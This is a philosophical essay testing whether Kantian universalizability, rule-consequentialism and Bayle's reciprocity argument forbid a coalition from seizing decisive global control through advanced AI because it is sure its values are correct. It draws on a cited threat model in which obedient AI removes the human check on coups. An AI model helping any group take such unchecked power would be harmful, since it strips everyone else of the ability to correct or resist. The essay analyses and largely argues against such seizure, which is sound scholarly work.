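# Does Universalizability Rule Out Seizing Power for the Sake of Correct Values?

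## The question and the tests applied to it

Universalizability is the idea in moral philosophy that a rule is fit to guide one person's conduct only if it could also hold for everyone else in the same position. Its everyday form is the question "What if everybody did that?" Philosophers have turned this question into several exact tests, which do not always give the same result. The rule at issue here is that a group should seize power if it is confident its moral values are correct and has the means to overrule everyone who disagrees.

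Suppose three coalitions, A, B and C, can each gain, within a year, an AI system that could overrule every government on earth. The system would give its holder decisive control, meaning power that no rival or combination of rivals could resist or reverse. Coalition A believes that the best future holds as much happiness as possible, even if that means replacing human beings with digital minds that feel more of it. Coalition B believes that humankind should live under a revealed religious law. Coalition C believes that human beings and wild nature should stay much as they are. No two of these visions can be realized together. The members of all three coalitions are sincere, do not seek personal gain, and remain sure of their views after hearing their rivals' arguments.

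The case is simplified, but some people think the real world could come close to it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. The research group Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems able to do all of their work, and obedient to one person or a handful, would remove this check. A very small group could then seize a state, even an established democracy. If that state led the world in AI, the group might go on to rule everyone else. Forethought had in mind systems far beyond those of early 2025, and noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

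The temptation to seize power is stronger if very good futures are a narrow target, as Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes them. Some readers of its drafts thought that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what is truly valuable and pursue it. *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that most people with power would do either. A coalition that believes it knows what is valuable may see the narrow target as a reason to seize power. That narrowness is just as much a reason for the coalition to doubt itself, since its own members may also be wrong about what is valuable.

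### Four rules for taking power

The coalitions could act on several different rules, and a good deal turns on which one they have in mind. Four of them go through the tests in the sections that follow:

- The named maxim: "Our group takes decisive control", with the group picked out by name.
- The truth maxim: "Whoever in fact holds the correct values takes decisive control".
- The confidence maxim: "Whoever is confident that their values are correct takes decisive control".
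- The prevention maxim: "Whoever can stop an imminent seizure of decisive control stops it and returns power to shared institutions".

When Coalition A states the named maxim, it becomes "Coalition A takes decisive control", which gives B and C no permission to do the same. The truth maxim applies to at most one of the three coalitions, and possibly to none, since all of them may be wrong. The confidence maxim applies to all three. The prevention maxim allows C to move against A when A is about to seize power, but C must then give the power up.

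The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, defined a "maxim" as the principle on which a person acts, which often reflects the person's wants or ignorance. He contrasted it with a law, the principle on which every rational being ought to act. A maxim specifies what the person does, in what circumstances, and for what end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* combines these three parts into a single resolution to do this kind of act, in this kind of situation, to bring about this end.

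The four sentences in the list are shorthand, because none of them states an end. In full, Coalition A's version of the confidence maxim would be "When we are confident that our values are correct and we have the means, we will take decisive control, in order to make the world run by those values."

The last clause matters because, as Korsgaard (1985) argues in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Kant's test is whether a person's reasons are good enough. She discusses an example from the earlier literature, a mother who resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth, and objects that this is no proper maxim because it leaves out the mother's reason. Her repaired version is a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. It is monstrous, but it now includes a reason that can be tested. In the same way, the end of making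 the world run by the correct values is part of what the coalitions have to defend, and one question is whether that end would survive if everyone pursued it by the same means.

### Kant's universal law test

Kant's universal law test is to act only on a maxim you could at the same time will to be a law for everyone. He also gives a version that is easier to picture, in which you imagine that your maxim is about to become a law of nature, so that people follow it as reliably as stones fall. Later Kantians, among them Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, turned the formula into a procedure with four steps:

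1. State the maxim, with its act, circumstances and end.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone in those circumstances acts on it, as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether you can coherently think of yourself acting on the maxim in that world.
4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

A maxim fails at the third step, through a contradiction in conception, if a world where everyone acts on it cannot be coherently conceived or would defeat the maxim's own purpose. It fails at the fourth, through a contradiction in the will, if such a world is conceivable but the agent could not rationally want it. Kant gives an example of each.

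The first is about a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay. His maxim is to borrow when he believes himself short of money, and to promise repayment although he knows it will never come. If this were a law of nature, everyone who felt short of money would make the same false promise, and everyone would know it. Lenders would have no reason to believe such promises, and Kant thinks that people would simply laugh at them. The maxim fails at the third step because the man cannot consistently picture himself getting money by a promise in a world where such promises get nobody any money.

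The man's single lie in the actual world does no such damage. It works because other people mostly keep their promises, and he needs them to go on doing so. Kant explains wrongdoing in general the same way. When we break a duty, we want the opposite of our maxim to remain the law while we make "an exception for ourselves".

Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, points out that Kant's example relies on a prediction about how people react to widespread lying, and that such predictions are often false. Airlines publish schedules that they know they cannot keep, yet passengers go on believing them and make plans that collapse when the flight is late. Millgram sees two ways out for a Kantian. One is to accept the psychological facts and adjust the moral conclusions to suit. The other, which he thinks is closer to Kant's spirit, is to treat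 the premise as a claim about how people ought to reason, so that a rational listener stops believing once the practice of lying is obvious. The objection has less force when the test is applied to A, B and C, because rival coalitions with the whole future at stake will watch each other closely, which makes them more like Millgram's rational listener than his airline passengers.

Kant's second example is about a man who is doing well and sees others in hardship. He wishes them no harm and takes nothing from them, but he does not care to help. His maxim, roughly, is to leave other people to their troubles so that he can get on with his own life. If this were a law of nature, nobody would help anybody. Such a world is conceivable, and Kant remarks that the human race might do better in it than in one where people talk warmly of sympathy and then cheat each other. So the maxim passes the third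 step. It fails at the fourth, because the man will sometimes need help himself, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it.

The test concerns what the man can will, not whether he would dislike the result. Millgram's reconstruction shows why it does not settle the matter if he says he is tough enough to manage without help. Nobody knows in advance which ends he will take up later in life, but everyone knows that some of them will require other people, such as someone to help lift a kitchen table or a stranger to give directions. A person who wills a world without help is therefore willing that his own projects, whatever they turn out to be, should regularly fail.

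The two failures have different consequences in the *Groundwork*. A maxim that cannot be thought as a law conflicts with a strict duty, which allows no exceptions to suit one's inclinations. A maxim that can be thought but not willed conflicts only with a wide duty, which leaves latitude. The duty to help others, for example, requires you to help sometimes and to some extent, but you may choose when. If seizing power failed only at the fourth step, the duty against it would be wide, and so would not always forbid it. Korsgaard sees the same difficulty about killing a child, where latitude is plainly out of place. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (2002), in lectures titled *What We Could Rationally Will*, recommends ignoring the reading on which the fourth step yields only wide duties. He asks instead whether the whole formula can show that some kinds of act are always wrong, or at least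 wrong unless special conditions hold, which is also the more useful question to ask about the coalitions.

### Two senses of universalizing

People who say that a rule must hold for everyone may mean one of two things. They may mean that the rule applies to everyone, so that if it permits Coalition A to take control, it permits anyone else in the same position to do so, whether or not anyone else tries. Or they may mean that we should imagine everyone acting on the rule and consider the world that results. In the running case, this is a world in which A, B and C all try to take decisive control in the same year.

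A rule can work well if everyone follows it but badly if only some people do. Take the rule "Never use force, even in defence". If everyone acts on it, there is no violence and nobody needs defending. But the rule also applies to a single peaceful person among violent neighbours, and it leaves him unable to protect himself or anyone else. Someone who only imagines everyone acting on the rule will miss this problem. Seizing power raises the opposite problem. Coalition A's rule gives B and C the same permission to take over, but A may be tempted to judge the rule only by the case where A acts alone, which might go smoothly.

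Kant's universal law test uses the sense in which everyone acts on the rule, and Parfit finds two versions of it in Kant's text. In the version he calls the Law of Nature Formula, you ask whether you could rationally will that everyone accepts your maxim and acts on it. In the Moral Belief Formula, you ask whether you could rationally will that everyone believes such acts are permissible. Parfit links the first to the question of what would happen if everybody did the same, and the second to "What if everyone thought like you?" The difference matters for the coalitions because a belief can do harm before anybody acts on it. If A, B and C all think that being confident makes it permissible to take control, and know this about each other, each has a reason to hurry, even if all three would have preferred to wait.

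Parfit also specifies that "everyone" means all the people to whom a maxim applies. "Care for my children," for example, applies only to parents. A coalition therefore does not help itself by pointing out that most people could never build such an AI system. The confidence maxim applies to whoever is confident and has the means, and in the running case that is three groups who want incompatible things.

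### Rule-consequentialism

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English utilitarian, thought Kant had failed to find any contradiction in everyone's adopting an immoral rule. Korsgaard quotes his complaint that Kant shows only that the results would be "such as no one would choose to incur". Kantians reject this account of the test, and Millgram stresses that a course of action with awful consequences can pass it. But a philosopher may well hold openly that a rule's results are what matter.

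Rule-consequentialists look for the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best expected results, with each possible result weighted by its likelihood, and hold that an act is wrong if those rules forbid it. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Brad Hooker frames the view in terms of the code that the overwhelming majority of each new generation would take to heart, and he gives some extra weight to the well-being of the worst off. He and others consider acceptance as well as obedience because a rule that people have taken to heart has effects beyond the acts it leads to. For instance, it can reassure people or make them afraid of each other.

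The rival view is act-consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if some available alternative would have produced more good. It permits a murder that does slightly more good than anything else the killer could have done. Rule-consequentialists forbid that murder, because a society whose members accept a rule against murder does better than one whose members do not. Even act-consequentialists seldom advise people to decide by working out the results of each act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists the reasons: people lack the information, gathering it may take more effort than the decision is worth, they make mistakes, and they could not trust one another if everyone broke promises whenever doing so seemed to produce more good. As an example of bias, Hooker notes that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also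 be best for the country.

The coalitions are open to the same bias on a larger scale. If Coalition A judges its takeover as a single act, it asks whether the takeover would do more good, by A's values, than anything else A could do. The answer will tend to be yes, and B and C will tend to reach the same answer about their own takeovers by the same reasoning. If A judges the rule instead, it may still measure results by its own values, but it has to count the cases in which B or C takes over first.

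## Being right and being sure: two different rules

A coalition's maxim could be to seize power "when our values are correct" or "when we are confident that our values are correct". Members of the coalition will hardly notice the difference, because nobody can sincerely say "I am sure of this, but it is false", but outsiders will notice it at once. If B's religious law is in fact the right way for humankind to live, the truth maxim applies only to B, while the confidence maxim still applies to all three coalitions. The truth maxim has a better chance of passing Kant's universal law test, and there is a good argument that it does pass.

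### Why the truth maxim seems to pass

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used a maxim similar to the truth maxim against Kant in *After Virtue* (1981). According to The Metasophist's *Summary of After Virtue by Alasdair MacIntyre*, he observed that "persecute all those who hold false religious beliefs" would pass Kant's test, and so would "Always eat mussels on Mondays in March". He concluded that a test that allows such maxims cannot be the foundation of morality. A Kantian can still condemn persecution using Kant's other principle, that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means, but MacIntyre thought Kant gave no good reason for accepting it.

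The persecution maxim might pass the universalizability test. Korsgaard says every maxim needs an end, so suppose this one's end is that the true religion should prevail. If the maxim were a law of nature, everyone would persecute false belief and so work towards the same result. Persecution of this kind works better the more people join in, whereas a lying borrower's trick stops working once everybody uses it. There is also no obvious contradiction in the will. The man who refuses to help others will some day need help himself, but a person whose beliefs are true has nothing to fear from the persecution of false ones.

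The truth maxim does at least as well. In a world where it holds as a law of nature, at most one coalition tries to seize power. If B is right, A and C stand aside without resisting, and the world comes to run by the correct values, which was the goal. If all three are wrong, none of them tries.

People with power have reasoned this way. In October 1553 the Protestant city of Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy, after a prosecution led by the reformer John Calvin. Kilcullen and Kukathas, in *Bayle & Religious Conflict*, describe how Calvin then defended the duty of rulers to suppress heresy by force. He foresaw the objection that Catholic rulers could use the same principle to suppress Protestants, and replied that Catholic persecution was impermissible because the Protestants were in the right.

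### Bayle's reciprocity argument

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher living in exile in Rotterdam, had good reason to think hard about Calvin's reply. In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had given French Protestants some toleration since 1598. His soldiers were already lodging in Protestant homes, where they robbed, beat and raped their hosts, and many families converted. The authorities had jailed Bayle's brother Jacob because they could not catch Bayle himself, and Jacob died in his cell that November. Catholic writers justified the forced conversions with a parable in Luke's gospel, in which a host whose guests have declined his invitation orders his servant to go out and "compel them to come in".

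In *Philosophical Commentary on the Words of the Gospel*, published anonymously in 1686, Bayle offered many arguments against this reading of the parable. The argument that bears on the truth maxim does not depend on which church is true. Bayle grants his opponents their premise, that God has commanded believers to establish the truth by fire and sword, and works out what would happen.

Bayle starts from conscience, by which he means a person's settled judgement that an act is good or bad. He takes God to be the source of the difference between good and bad, so he thinks a person who acts against that judgement knowingly defies God, which is wrong even when the judgement is mistaken. He imagines two men who each meet an honest beggar in real need and firmly but wrongly conclude that he is a cheat whom it would be a sin to help. One gives him money anyway, and the other sends him away with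 hard words. Bayle argues that the giver acts worse, because his gift has no more moral worth than a coin that a machine happens to throw into the beggar's cap, whereas the other man was at least trying to do right.

A reader who does not believe in God can accept much of this. Fischer (2011), in *Bayle's Theory of Toleration*, imagines a woman who presses a button that she believes will destroy a city, but it makes a thousand kittens happy instead. We still blame her, because she did what she thought was wrong.

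People who are commanded to establish the truth first have to decide what it is, and each of them can only put forward what he already believes. The different sects will apply the command to their own religions because, as Bayle puts it, they "know no other Truth but this". His example is a sincere Socinian, a member of a sect that denied the Trinity and that almost all other Christians considered heretical. On hearing the command, the Socinian can fight for his doctrine, ignore its fate, or help to ruin it. He obeys the command as he understands it only if he fights, so conscience obliges him to fight. Bayle compares him to a servant who is ordered to kill the wolves on his master's estate and kills the foxes by mistake. A sensible master would blame that servant less than one who killed neither.

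Bayle expects his opponents to say that the Socinian has a fourth choice, to give up his error. He agrees that this would be best, but says the Socinian can do it only once he recognizes the truth as the truth. If the Socinian has searched as hard as he can and is more convinced than before, telling him to keep searching until he agrees with his critics is telling him to spend his life in speculation and never act.

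Solère (2016), in *The Coherence of Bayle’s Theory of Toleration*, calls this the reciprocity argument and sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that God commanded the use of force to make converts.
2. The purpose of the command would be to protect and enlarge the true church.
3. Every sect believes that it is the true church.
4. So every sect would persecute every other sect, including the one that really is the true church.
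5. So the command might lead to the destruction of the true church, which is contrary to its purpose.

The result resembles a contradiction in conception, though Bayle wrote a century before Kant's *Groundwork*. Like the borrower's lying promise, the command defeats its own purpose once everyone acts on it, because it sends every other church to war against the true one. Bayle adds that a persecutor who argues well makes his own position worse, because a church persecuted in one country may be persuaded by his arguments and use them to justify persecution where it is stronger. He writes, "Each Party will engross the Proofs, the Command, the Rights of Truth."

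The fifth step is only that the true church *might* be destroyed. If that church were the strongest everywhere, the command could serve its purpose well enough. So the argument works only if the rivals are strong as well as sincere, as A, B and C are in the running case.

Suppose the three coalitions agree that the confidence maxim was crude and adopt the truth maxim instead. A's members reason that whoever holds the correct values should take control, that their own values are correct, and that A must therefore take control. The members of B and C reason the same way. Everyone is sincere and understands the rule. At most one coalition has applied it correctly, but all three try to take control, just as they would have under the confidence maxim.

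A coalition might try to improve its rule by requiring evidence as well as truth, for instance "Whoever has the best-supported values takes decisive control". That would restrain a group that had never examined its views, but not A, B or C. Like Bayle's Socinian at the end of his search, they have heard their rivals' arguments and still think their own are better.

### "But only the true church has the right"

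Bayle's opponents replied that false churches might well claim the right to use force, but they would be usurping it, because only the true church had lawful authority. Bayle called this reply their only remaining "Starting-hole", meaning a hole through which a hunted animal escapes. Calvin had made the same reply, and Coalition A will make it too when someone points out that B is using A's reasoning.

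In Solère's reconstruction, Bayle responds by asking whether the heretics would be to blame. Theologians already accepted that a person is innocent if his ignorance is invincible, meaning that he could not have overcome it by honest effort. Bayle argues that ignorance about doctrines such as the Trinity can be invincible, since nobody has ever settled them by proof. So if God had commanded force, a heretic who had searched honestly would do nothing wrong by attacking the true church. God would have made its destruction an innocent act, which is absurd.

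This response relies on God as the author of the command, and the coalitions' rule has no such author. Without that premise, the opponents' answer is partly right. If B alone holds the correct values, and if correct values confer a right to rule, then B alone has that right, and A and C are mistaken to claim it. The reciprocity argument does not disprove this. But A and C can give the same answer, so it does not help anyone find out which coalition should stand down. Kilcullen and Kukathas make the same point about the churches, observing that appealing to the rights of truth cannot resolve a dispute about what the truth is.

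In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called this way of reasoning "the logic of persecutors", which holds that we may persecute others because we are right, but they must not persecute us because they are wrong. He wrote that people unwilling to adopt this logic must beware of accepting a principle they would resent as a gross injustice if it were applied to them.

### Locke and Proast

The English philosopher John Locke published a more famous defence of toleration three years after Bayle's. Two of his reasons, as Solère summarizes them, were that religion consists of inner conviction and that the state can act only on people's bodies. If so, a ruler cannot save souls by force.

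Jonas Proast, an Anglican clergyman, replied in 1690 that fines and penalties do not produce belief by themselves but can make people attend to arguments they would otherwise have ignored. Augustine, whose writings Catholic apologists quoted against the French Protestants, had said much the same of the Donatists, a dissident Christian movement in Roman North Africa. Fischer relates that Augustine had once opposed forced conversion but changed his mind when he saw whole towns return to the Catholic church. Bayle answered that fear of punishment and hope of reward make people bad at telling good reasons from bad ones. But his answer concerns how often force works, and Fischer rightly remarks that it does not show that force is wrong when it does work.

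Locke's two reasons are even weaker against the coalitions than they were against Proast. Coalition A does not need to convert anyone, because with decisive control it could make the world run by its values even if no outsider came to share them. Arguments that rest on the weakness of force therefore do little against it.

In his later letters against Proast, Locke moved closer to the reciprocity argument. Proast wanted rulers to use force only on behalf of the true religion. Locke replied that a ruler has to rely on his own belief about which religion is true, so in practice such a duty would lead the king of France and the sultan to use force for their own faiths. Neither this argument nor Bayle's depends on whether force can change minds. Solère credits the philosopher Rainer Forst with showing that the reciprocity argument protects Bayle from Proast's objection to Locke.

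### The sincere persecutor

The objection that Bayle found most embarrassing starts from his own premise that people must always follow their consciences. If that is true, his book against persecution would imply that a fanatic whose conscience orders him to persecute has a duty to do so. Pierre Jurieu, Bayle's former friend and fellow exile, attacked the book along these lines, and scholars still disagree about whether the objection can be answered.

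Solère thinks that it does, and that critics have run together two stages of the argument. When Bayle says that a persecuting heretic would do a good act, he is still supposing that God has commanded force. Once he drops that supposition, persecution is a bad act. Only a good act that conscience approves is innocent. A bad act that conscience approves is a sin, a good act that conscience condemns is a worse sin, and a bad act that conscience condemns is the worst of all. The sincere persecutor therefore sins if he persecutes and sins more gravely if he refrains. Solère accepts that this leaves him no innocent option and points out that many theologians of the time said the same about mistaken consciences. The persecutor is to blame for his position, since he could have learned through reason that forcing other people's consciences is wrong. The public authorities may stop him by force if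 persuasion fails. This is not persecution, since they are preventing an act and leaving his beliefs alone.

Hickson (2025), in *Racionalismo, ceticismo e a coerência do Commentaire Philosophique de Bayle*, agrees that Bayle does not contradict himself but thinks he concedes more to the persecutor than Solère allows. The evidence comes partly from a letter Bayle published in 1685, in which a master leaves home and tells his servant to admit only visitors whose certificates carry a certain mark. The servant must admit a man whose forged certificate looks genuine to him, and must turn away the master's son if the son's certificate looks false. The master may later punish the servant for carelessness, but the servant's duty at the door still depended on what he believed. On this reading, a sincere persecutor has a right and a duty to persecute, even if he formed his beliefs hastily, although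 what he does is wrong in itself. Hickson treats this as a practical problem for lawmakers, who will have to override the persecutor's right in order to protect everyone else's rights.

The line Solère's defence draws between excusable and inexcusable error is the more troublesome part for the coalitions. Bayle excuses mistakes about obscure religious doctrine but not about morality, because he believes that anyone who makes the effort to reason can learn what is right and wrong. Coalitions A, B and C disagree about morality, so A could use Bayle's view to argue that anyone can reach its values by reasoning, and that B and C therefore have no excuse for rejecting them.

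The reciprocity argument still holds, because none of its steps depends on blame. It requires only that people will apply the command to whatever they believe to be true. Even if B's members are culpably wrong, they will still try to take control, and A will still have to live in a world where they do. Whether they deserve blame matters for how we judge them afterwards, and for Bayle's case against a God who commands force.

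### Does the argument forbid acting on any conviction?

One might object that this argument proves too much. A judge who sends someone to prison for murder acts on a belief that may be mistaken, and so does a doctor who operates or a parliament that passes a tax. If a rule is unacceptable because other people will misapply it, perhaps no one is permitted to do anything.

Bayle's argument rules out acting on one's beliefs only by means that would defeat their purpose if mistaken people used them too. Suppose God had ordered the true church to win converts by books, sermons, gifts and good example. Bayle says that every false church would at once feel bound to do the same, just as it would if the order were to use fire and sword. But the true church could still go on making its case.

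Mill raises this objection to his own view in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars. People have to act on their best judgement, so why should they not also suppress opinions they are sure are harmful? He answers that presuming an opinion to be true because it has survived every opportunity to contest it is very different from assuming its truth in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. We have a right to rely on our opinions when we act only because others are free to contradict us. Mill did not object to feeling sure, and used "assumption of infallibility" to mean deciding a question for other people without letting them hear what can be said on the other side.

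Mill's most telling example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and philosopher, whom he considered as fair-minded and well educated as anyone of his age. Marcus believed that Christianity was false and would dissolve society, and he permitted its persecution. Mill asks anyone who would punish people for spreading an opinion whether he is wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius was.

Mill is writing about speech, and applying his distinction to power takes a further step. Even if Coalition A promised that people could go on criticizing its values after the takeover, nobody could reverse its decisive control, so a critic who won the argument could change nothing unless A agreed that he had won. Parliaments and judges can act while they are unsure because other people have the power to correct them. A parliament that passes a bad tax may lose the next election, and a court of appeal may free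 a man whom a judge convicted. A's members may have met Mill's condition up to the day of the takeover, since they listened to their rivals and were not persuaded. After that day, the fact that nobody had overturned their rule would not be evidence in its favour.

### Pruss on what a maxim contains

So far the case against the truth maxim has depended on how people would apply it. A defender can reply that Kant's test applies to maxims, and that a maxim does not include the agent's chances of getting the facts wrong. Pruss (2000) gives the best argument for this in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*.

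Pruss was responding to Korsgaard's argument about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. The murderer conceals his purpose, but you have seen through him. Korsgaard argued that your lie would still work if everyone lied to murderers, because the murderer would suppose that you took him for an ordinary visitor. Pruss replied that she had changed the maxim, without saying so, to "Lie to people you believe to be murderers". If people lie to murderers whether or not they recognize them, then a murderer who knows what he is can infer that you will lie to him, and the lie fails. Whether the lie can be universalized therefore depends on whether the belief belongs in the maxim.

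Pruss argues that a person's maxim usually does not refer to her own beliefs. A person deliberating thinks "he is a murderer", not "I believe that he is a murderer". Maxims also express what people value, and someone who wants to learn from the wise does not value learning from those who merely seem wise to her. Pruss also considers what it would take to help someone carry out her maxim. Suppose a philanthropist who knows little about science wants to fund worthwhile research. If her maxim were to fund whatever she believed to be worthwhile, a friend could help her by making sure that her cheques reached the quacks she admired. But really helping her means correcting her mistake about the quacks, so her maxim must be to fund research that is worthwhile.

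If Pruss is right, a sincere coalition acts on the truth maxim. A's members want the world to run by the correct values, not by whatever values they are confident of, and a friend trying to help them would have to tell them if they had the wrong ones. The confidence maxim is then a misdescription, just as "Lie to people you believe to be murderers" is.

Pruss sees that his account has an odd consequence when a maxim becomes a universal law, because in a world where people lie to all murderers, they must lie even to murderers they take to be decent people. He answers that under a law of nature, people do what the maxim describes by natural causality and need not know that the circumstances hold. If the truth maxim were such a law, the coalition with the correct values would take control without anyone having to work out which coalition it was. The truth maxim and MacIntyre's maxim both pass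 because nobody in such a world can misapply them.

There are two reasons to doubt that Kant's test should be run in such a world. First, Kant's own borrower resolves to make a lying promise when he *believes* himself short of money, so at least one of Kant's standard examples includes a belief. Second, *The Interconnection of Willing and Believing in Kant's and Kantian Ethics* (2014) distinguishes the demand to conform to universal law from Kant's formula, which asks whether *you could will* your maxim as a law. What people can will depends on what they believe about the world. Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle because he did not know that it was impossible. An agent with false beliefs may therefore pass Kant's formula with a maxim that does not conform to universal law. By the same reasoning, a coalition with accurate beliefs about its rivals will find it harder to will the truth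 maxim, since it knows that they would apply the rule to themselves.

The article also considers whether Kant could accept this result by letting each person's conscience be the judge. Kant wrote that, as far as guilt or innocence goes, nothing more can be required of someone who has followed his conscience. But according to the article, Kant also says conscience must judge whether a person has taken due care to find out what he may do, so sincerity alone may not excuse a persecutor.

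Kant's remarks on Abraham suggest what due care might involve. In Genesis, Abraham prepares to kill his son because God has told him to. According to Jewish Theological Seminary's *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, Kant objects that Abraham could be certain that murder is wrong, but never that he had received or understood God's words correctly. Coalition B, which relies on revelation, is in much the same position. A and C do not rely on revelation, but they can also ask whether they are as certain about which future is best as they are that overruling everyone by force wrongs people. If they are less certain about which future is best, due care weighs against the takeover.

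### A standard that nobody can apply

Pruss's last argument for keeping beliefs out of maxims is a medical case. A drug cures disease D, which is unpleasant but not deadly. It kills patients with disease E, which is also not deadly and which even well-trained doctors easily mistake for D. Pruss thinks it is plainly right to give the drug to a patient one knows has D. But if every doctor gave it to the patients she *thought* she knew had D, the deaths would outweigh the relief. He concludes that adding the belief to the maxim makes a permissible act fail the universalizability test.

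A hospital manager could accept all of this and still refuse to post the rule "Give the drug to patients whom you know to have D" on the ward. The rule is true, but doctors who did their best to follow it would kill people. Demanding more of the doctors would not help. Pruss considers requiring that the doctor also know that she knows, but grants that doctors who merely thought they met this condition might still do more harm than good. A sensible manager would order a laboratory test that tells D from E, or keep the drug locked up until there was one.

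The difference between a standard and a guide also matters in courts. "Punish the guilty and nobody else" is a correct standard for criminal justice, but no legal system relies on it alone. Judges and juries use rules of evidence, a burden of proof and a right of appeal, all of which they can apply without already knowing who is guilty.

The truth maxim may be a correct standard in this sense, though Bayle would deny even that, since he thought it wrong for the true church to use force. Suppose a being who knew everything about value could truthfully say which of A, B and C, if any, ought to rule. The coalitions could still act on that standard only by consulting their own convictions, and no laboratory test exists to show whose convictions are correct. A political rule that people can follow despite their disagreements needs a condition that opponents can check in the same way, such as who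 won the most votes or whose term of office has expired. If A announces that whoever holds the correct values should take control, B and C learn exactly what they would have learned if A had announced the confidence maxim, which is that A intends to take control as soon as it can.

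## Rules written to favour one's own side

Coalition A need not rely on the confidence maxim or the truth maxim. Kant's test applies to maxims, and A's members word their own. They can add and drop conditions until they have a rule that B and C cannot use, and only then ask whether it could hold for everyone. The result would be a tailored maxim, meaning one whose author chose its conditions so that it would pass the test or favour the author. Such a maxim is also called "gerrymandered", after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to suit one party.

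### How a narrow description defeats the test

Anscombe's *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) contains the best-known complaint about this weakness. Kant was so strict about lying, she wrote, that it never occurred to him that the relevant description of a lie might be "a lie in such-and-such circumstances" rather than just a lie. She concluded that his test is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an act are relevant. She made the same objection to Mill, who did not notice that murders and thefts can also be described in other ways. Rule-consequentialists therefore face this difficulty as much as Kantians do, since they too must decide which rule an act falls under.

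Timmons explains in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* that anyone who tests an act by universalizing it first has to describe it in general terms. Every act has a vast number of true descriptions, and the verdict may depend on which one is used. Tomasik, in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a policewoman called Paula arrests a robber called Robby. She presumably thinks she is following the rule that police officers should arrest robbers, but the arrest also fits "Everyone should arrest robbers", "Paula should arrest Robby" and even "Everyone should arrest everyone else in the world".

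Paula is honest, but a dishonest person can exploit the same freedom. Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, discuss Parfit's example of a thief whose maxim is to steal wallets from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. If this were a universal law, hardly anyone would lose a wallet because of it, so the thief can take the money and will the law without fearing for himself. Anyone could do the same for any act by adding enough detail to the maxim. Sneddon (2011) calls this practice "maxim-fiddling" in *A New Kantian Response to Maxim-Fiddling*.

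Suppose A's system is four months ahead of B's and seven months ahead of C's. A's members could tailor their rule in at least four ways:

- The named maxim: "Coalition A takes decisive control."
- The founding rule: "Whichever group nine engineers founded in this city takes decisive control." Only Coalition A fits the description.
- The doctrine rule: "Whoever aims at the greatest possible happiness takes decisive control." A has put its own doctrine where the truth maxim has "the correct values".
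- The threshold rule: "Whoever is at least three months ahead of every rival takes decisive control." A has set the figure just below its own lead.

If any of these rules were a law of nature this year, A would take over and neither B nor C would try, so no attempts would conflict. A would also be glad to live in such a world. All four rules therefore seem to pass, for much the same reason as the thief's rule does.

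These rules are not equally suspicious, though. The threshold rule might even be proposed in good faith, because a group with a long lead could perhaps take over with less bloodshed, and many sensible rules have numerical cut-offs, such as the minimum driving age. A reply to tailoring should distinguish conditions proposed in good faith from those chosen to favour one's own side.

### The maxim the coalition really acts on

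O'Neill, in a 1975 book that Timmons quotes, thought that Kant had already solved the problem, because the principle to test is the one the person acts on or proposes to act on. The thief can recite the line about strawberries, but his real maxim is to take wallets when he can get away with it.

An obvious way to find the real maxim is to ask whether the person would still have acted without the added detail. Would the thief have left the wallet alone if the woman had been eating cherries? Mandle, in *Maxims*, gives some support to this method. He treats maxims as causal laws that explain a person's actions, like laws of nature except that each applies only to that person. If he is right, a detail whose absence would not have changed the action is not part of the maxim, just as a stone's colour is not part of the law by which it falls.

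The founding rule fails this test. A's members would surely go ahead if their nine engineers had met in some other city, so the city is not part of their maxim. The threshold rule may fail too, because if A's lead shrank to two months, its members might lower the threshold to six weeks instead of calling off the takeover.

Whether a group's name belongs in its maxim depends on the members' motives. If they would stand aside for another group with the same values and a better chance of success, the name plays no part in their motive. But some groups would not stand aside. The members of a criminal gang want power for the gang, so "our group takes control" accurately states the maxim they act on. Asking about real motives therefore does not remove the name from a maxim when the real motive is partiality.

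People also misread their own motives. O'Neill accepts that a person's maxim may contain errors from ignorance, bias or self-deception, and concludes that Kant's theory can show how to decide rightly but not whether the act itself is right. She advises people to vet their maxims carefully. Timmons points out that this advice seems to require an account of moral relevance, because people don't have to cure morally harmless ignorance, such as ignorance of the nerve processes behind their own movements. Mandle also thinks we have limited access to our own maxims. A coalition's motives are harder to identify than one person's, since its members may have joined for different reasons.

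The doctrine rule is the hardest case, because the question about the absent detail has two answers. If A's members kept their present beliefs but the only possible takeover would impose B's religious law, they would refuse it, so the doctrine of happiness does affect what they do. If they had instead grown up in B's faith and held it just as firmly, they would presumably seize power for the religious law. This suggests that they are moved by their certainty and have been acting on the confidence maxim all along.

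A's members can reply that the second supposition proves little. A doctor whose teachers had told her that mercury cures fevers would have prescribed mercury, but this does not show that she now prescribes whatever she happens to believe in. She prescribes a drug because it cures people. Any sincere person can say that they would have had other reasons if they had led another life, and that their present reasons are still their own. The reply seems fair, and it means the question that exposes the thief does not expose a coalition that sincerely acts on its own doctrine.

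### What counts as morally relevant

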